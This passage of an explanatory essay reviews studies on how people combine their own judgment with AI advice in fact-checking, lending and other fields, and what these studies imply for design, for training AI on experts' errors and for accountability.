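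Designers can update the method for a new model without repeating the human experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Letting people decide every statement with the help of the model's estimates would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Many of the model's remaining errors may not be errors, since the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 that the researchers checked.

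The experiment also suggests that laypeople and professionals may need different training. The laypeople lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own findings too much. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment weighted their own reading about right but gave the AI too little weight. The two groups also did different tasks, so it is only a hypothesis that expertise explains the difference.

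### Showing professionals less

Making the predictions less precise neither helped nor harmed the fact-checkers, but it clearly helped a group of lending professionals. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's score as a probability, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

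Giving people less information can help them make better decisions. Suppose a loan officer should approve a loan whenever the AI puts the chance of repayment above 50%, but distrusts the AI and approves only above 65%. The officer wrongly denies loans with scores between 50% and 65%. If the AI reports only that the score is above 50%, and such scores average 75%, the officer will approve all of these loans. This works because the message groups the loans the officer would wrongly deny with loans the officer would approve anyway.

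The threshold has to be in the right place. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good choice, when the designer doesn't know what the officer thinks of each case, is the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from denying to approving:

threshold = loss from a bad loan / (loss from a bad loan + gain from a good loan)

In the experiment, both kinds of mistake cost the same, so the threshold was 50%. If a bad loan lost four times as much as a good loan earned, the threshold would be 80%.

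Specialists who saw the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full probability and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full probability. The 50% threshold also beat the other two thresholds, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain.

However, these specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. The simplified score closed 4 points, or 40%, of the gap between specialists who saw the full probability and perfect users of the AI, so specialists would still have done about 6 points better by following the AI. The method is therefore most useful where the law or the employer requires a human decision. It could do harm if officers have soft information, because an officer who knows about a pending lawsuit needs to know whether the score was 51% or 95%.

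Specialists with less industry experience did worse without AI and gained more from it. Men gained nearly four times as much as women, although the two groups were equally accurate without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from past decisions that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but they did not test this.

### Helping loan officers disagree at the right time

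Simplified scores push people towards the AI's answer. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment in lending, tested ways to help people recognise when to reject it. Evaluators made their own decision on each application, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale.

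The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, a rare case of complementarity among professionals. Showing the rationale increased the benefit of working together when information was rich but reduced it when information was limited, perhaps because evaluators then had too little to check the rationale against.

Evaluators were most successful when they noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant even though most of the factors it highlights are favourable. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to do so when it was wrong. Evaluators also disagreed when their judgment differed from the algorithm's in other ways, but this didn't improve their decisions.

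The experiment showed evaluators the algorithm's rationale, as Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. It is sometimes described as encouraging scepticism, and the article's own introduction says officers were "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations. Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more accurate. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main benefit was that evaluators turned away fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more risky ones.

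*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of Lu's research, describes a separate field experiment on small loans in which people did receive instructions to see themselves as the main authority. Those people processed the information more deeply and used the AI's recommendations more selectively, and their decisions were no worse. This doesn't show that telling people to take charge makes them more accurate.

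It may also help to tell people what the AI doesn't know. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarises experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on forecasting demand. When people averaged their own forecast with the algorithm's, they tended to give the algorithm's the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. Listing the algorithm's inputs helped them see when they had something to add.

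Professionals may not ask for AI explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. If an employer lets staff switch explanations off, the people who need them most may therefore not use them.

### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Experts may tire of even good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested whether they would listen more to an AI that sometimes stays silent. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. Half had an AI that always gave advice. The other half were told that their AI gave advice only when it judged this to be beneficial, but it actually stayed silent on two randomly chosen decisions. Both AIs then gave the same advice on the last two decisions.

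The researchers counted the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest as experts. These are the shares of advice that each group accepted on the last two decisions:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts was not. The researchers think that when the AI stayed silent, experts didn't have to keep weighing its view against their own, while non-experts had to make a difficult decision without help.

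Accepting more advice didn't necessarily lead to better decisions, because each question had two equally good answers and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other. Exploratory evidence suggests that silence also made the self-rated experts more accurate, but this needs confirmation. The AI that always advised also recommended pointless switches in the earlier decisions, when the other AI was silent, so the experts may have been reacting to unhelpful advice rather than to the amount of advice. The instructions also described the quieter AI as selective, and this description may have mattered as much as the silence.

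A real system would choose when to withhold advice, and could do so for a good reason. The paper cites Noti and Chen (2023) on AI that advises only when it is likely to improve on the person's own judgment. Wolczynski and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to each person's strengths.

### Training AI on what experts miss

Developers usually train and select an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own. Amin and colleagues argue that developers should instead judge an AI adviser by its marginal value to the user. For an expert, this means training the AI to do well on the cases that experts get wrong, even if it does worse on the cases they find easy.

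Suppose the expert in the hundred-case example can choose between the original AI, which is right on 88 cases, and a specialised one that is right on 80. The specialised AI is right on 12 of the 15 cases the expert gets wrong, compared with 8 for the original.

| Cases out of 100 | Original AI | Specialised AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both expert and AI right | 80 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 8 | 12 |
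| Only the expert right | 5 | 17 |
| Best possible team | 93 | 97 |
| Team if the expert follows 75% of right advice and 25% of wrong advice | 89.75 | 89.75 |

The specialised AI makes a higher team score possible, but this expert gains nothing from it because it also gives more bad advice on cases the expert would have got right. The expert would benefit only if the AI could withhold advice on such cases. If it did so on 12 of the 17 cases where only the expert is right, and still advised on all of the expert's mistakes, the team would score 92.75. Training an AI on experts' gaps therefore works best when the AI can also withhold advice selectively.

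The same AI would be a poor choice for laypeople, because a layperson who accepted every answer would score 80 with it instead of 88. The two groups may therefore need different products, even if those products use the same underlying model.

To build such a system, developers need cases that experts have judged without AI, along with correct answers that don't depend on those experts' opinions. Such cases become harder to collect once everyone uses AI. A hospital might need to have doctors keep reading some scans without AI, to train the next version and to check whether the doctors' skills are changing.

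### Laypeople or experts first

The case for helping laypeople first is that they have more to gain and often can't see an expert. Suppose 1,000 people have a legal problem and a free clinic has enough lawyers for 200 of them. If the accuracy figures from the hundred-case example apply, giving the lawyers AI raises their accuracy from 85% to about 90%, so about 10 more of those 200 people get the right answer. Giving AI to the other 800 raises their accuracy from 60% to 83%, so 184 more of them get the right answer.

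The second figure depends on laypeople being able to describe their problem and recognise the right answer. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did no better than those using their normal sources, and a similar result here would reduce the figure from 184 to zero. Lawyers know which facts to ask for and are more likely to notice an answer that doesn't fit. AI may also help them work faster. If it saves them a fifth of their time, they can see 250 people instead of 200, and the total gain from assisting them rises from 10 to about 24. Even then, the 800 people without a lawyer would gain as much if they improved by only about 3 points on average.

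The case for giving laypeople AI assistance is strong where a tool has been shown to help them, and weak where the only evidence is the model's exam scores. The severity of errors can also change the decision, because a few missed emergencies could outweigh many correct answers about minor complaints.

Experts have the strongest claim to AI assistance when they have information the AI lacks. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed more when they used soft information. Experts can also supply such information before the AI decides, instead of overruling it afterwards. The *Management Science* introduction describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, with larger gains for high-margin products and those with little sales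 history.

Experts and laypeople don't always compete for AI assistance. Giving a chatbot to one more person costs little, while experts' time is scarce. A legal clinic could let an AI interview every client, answer routine questions, and refer people to a lawyer when the case is unusual or the answer is uncertain. The fact-checking experiment supports dividing cases this way, but its participants received the relevant facts in a single sentence, so a clinic would also have to check how often the AI was confident only because the client had left something out.

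### Responsibility and access to professionals

The most accurate arrangement may leave nobody clearly responsible for mistakes. Patients can sue a doctor, and regulators can discipline one. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses, so an organisation may have to involve a person even if the AI would do better alone.

Requiring a person to approve the AI's recommendation doesn't ensure that they could have prevented a mistake. A loan officer who sees only "above 50%" remains responsible for the decision but has less information to question or defend it. In the confirmation tree, someone has independently reached every final answer, which is a better basis for responsibility than approval of the AI's recommendation. But the organisation still has to decide who answers for a mistake that the first person and the AI both made. In the ASU interview, Lu argues that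 banks should hold the whole decision system accountable, which means defining who has authority, setting rules for overriding the AI and regularly reviewing wrongful approvals and rejections.

Laypeople who act on a chatbot's answer usually bear the consequences of a mistake themselves. A lawyer owes clients a duty of care and often has insurance that can compensate clients for mistakes. Advice from a chatbot therefore doesn't offer the same protection, even if it is as accurate as a lawyer's.

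People also need professionals for things other than answers. Someone with a correct diagnosis from a chatbot may still need a prescription, or a lawyer to argue their well-written complaint in court. In the savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues, customers were more willing to follow advice when a banker was involved, even though the bankers didn't make it more accurate. A health service that replaced appointments with an equally accurate chatbot could leave some patients knowing what treatment they need but unable to get it.
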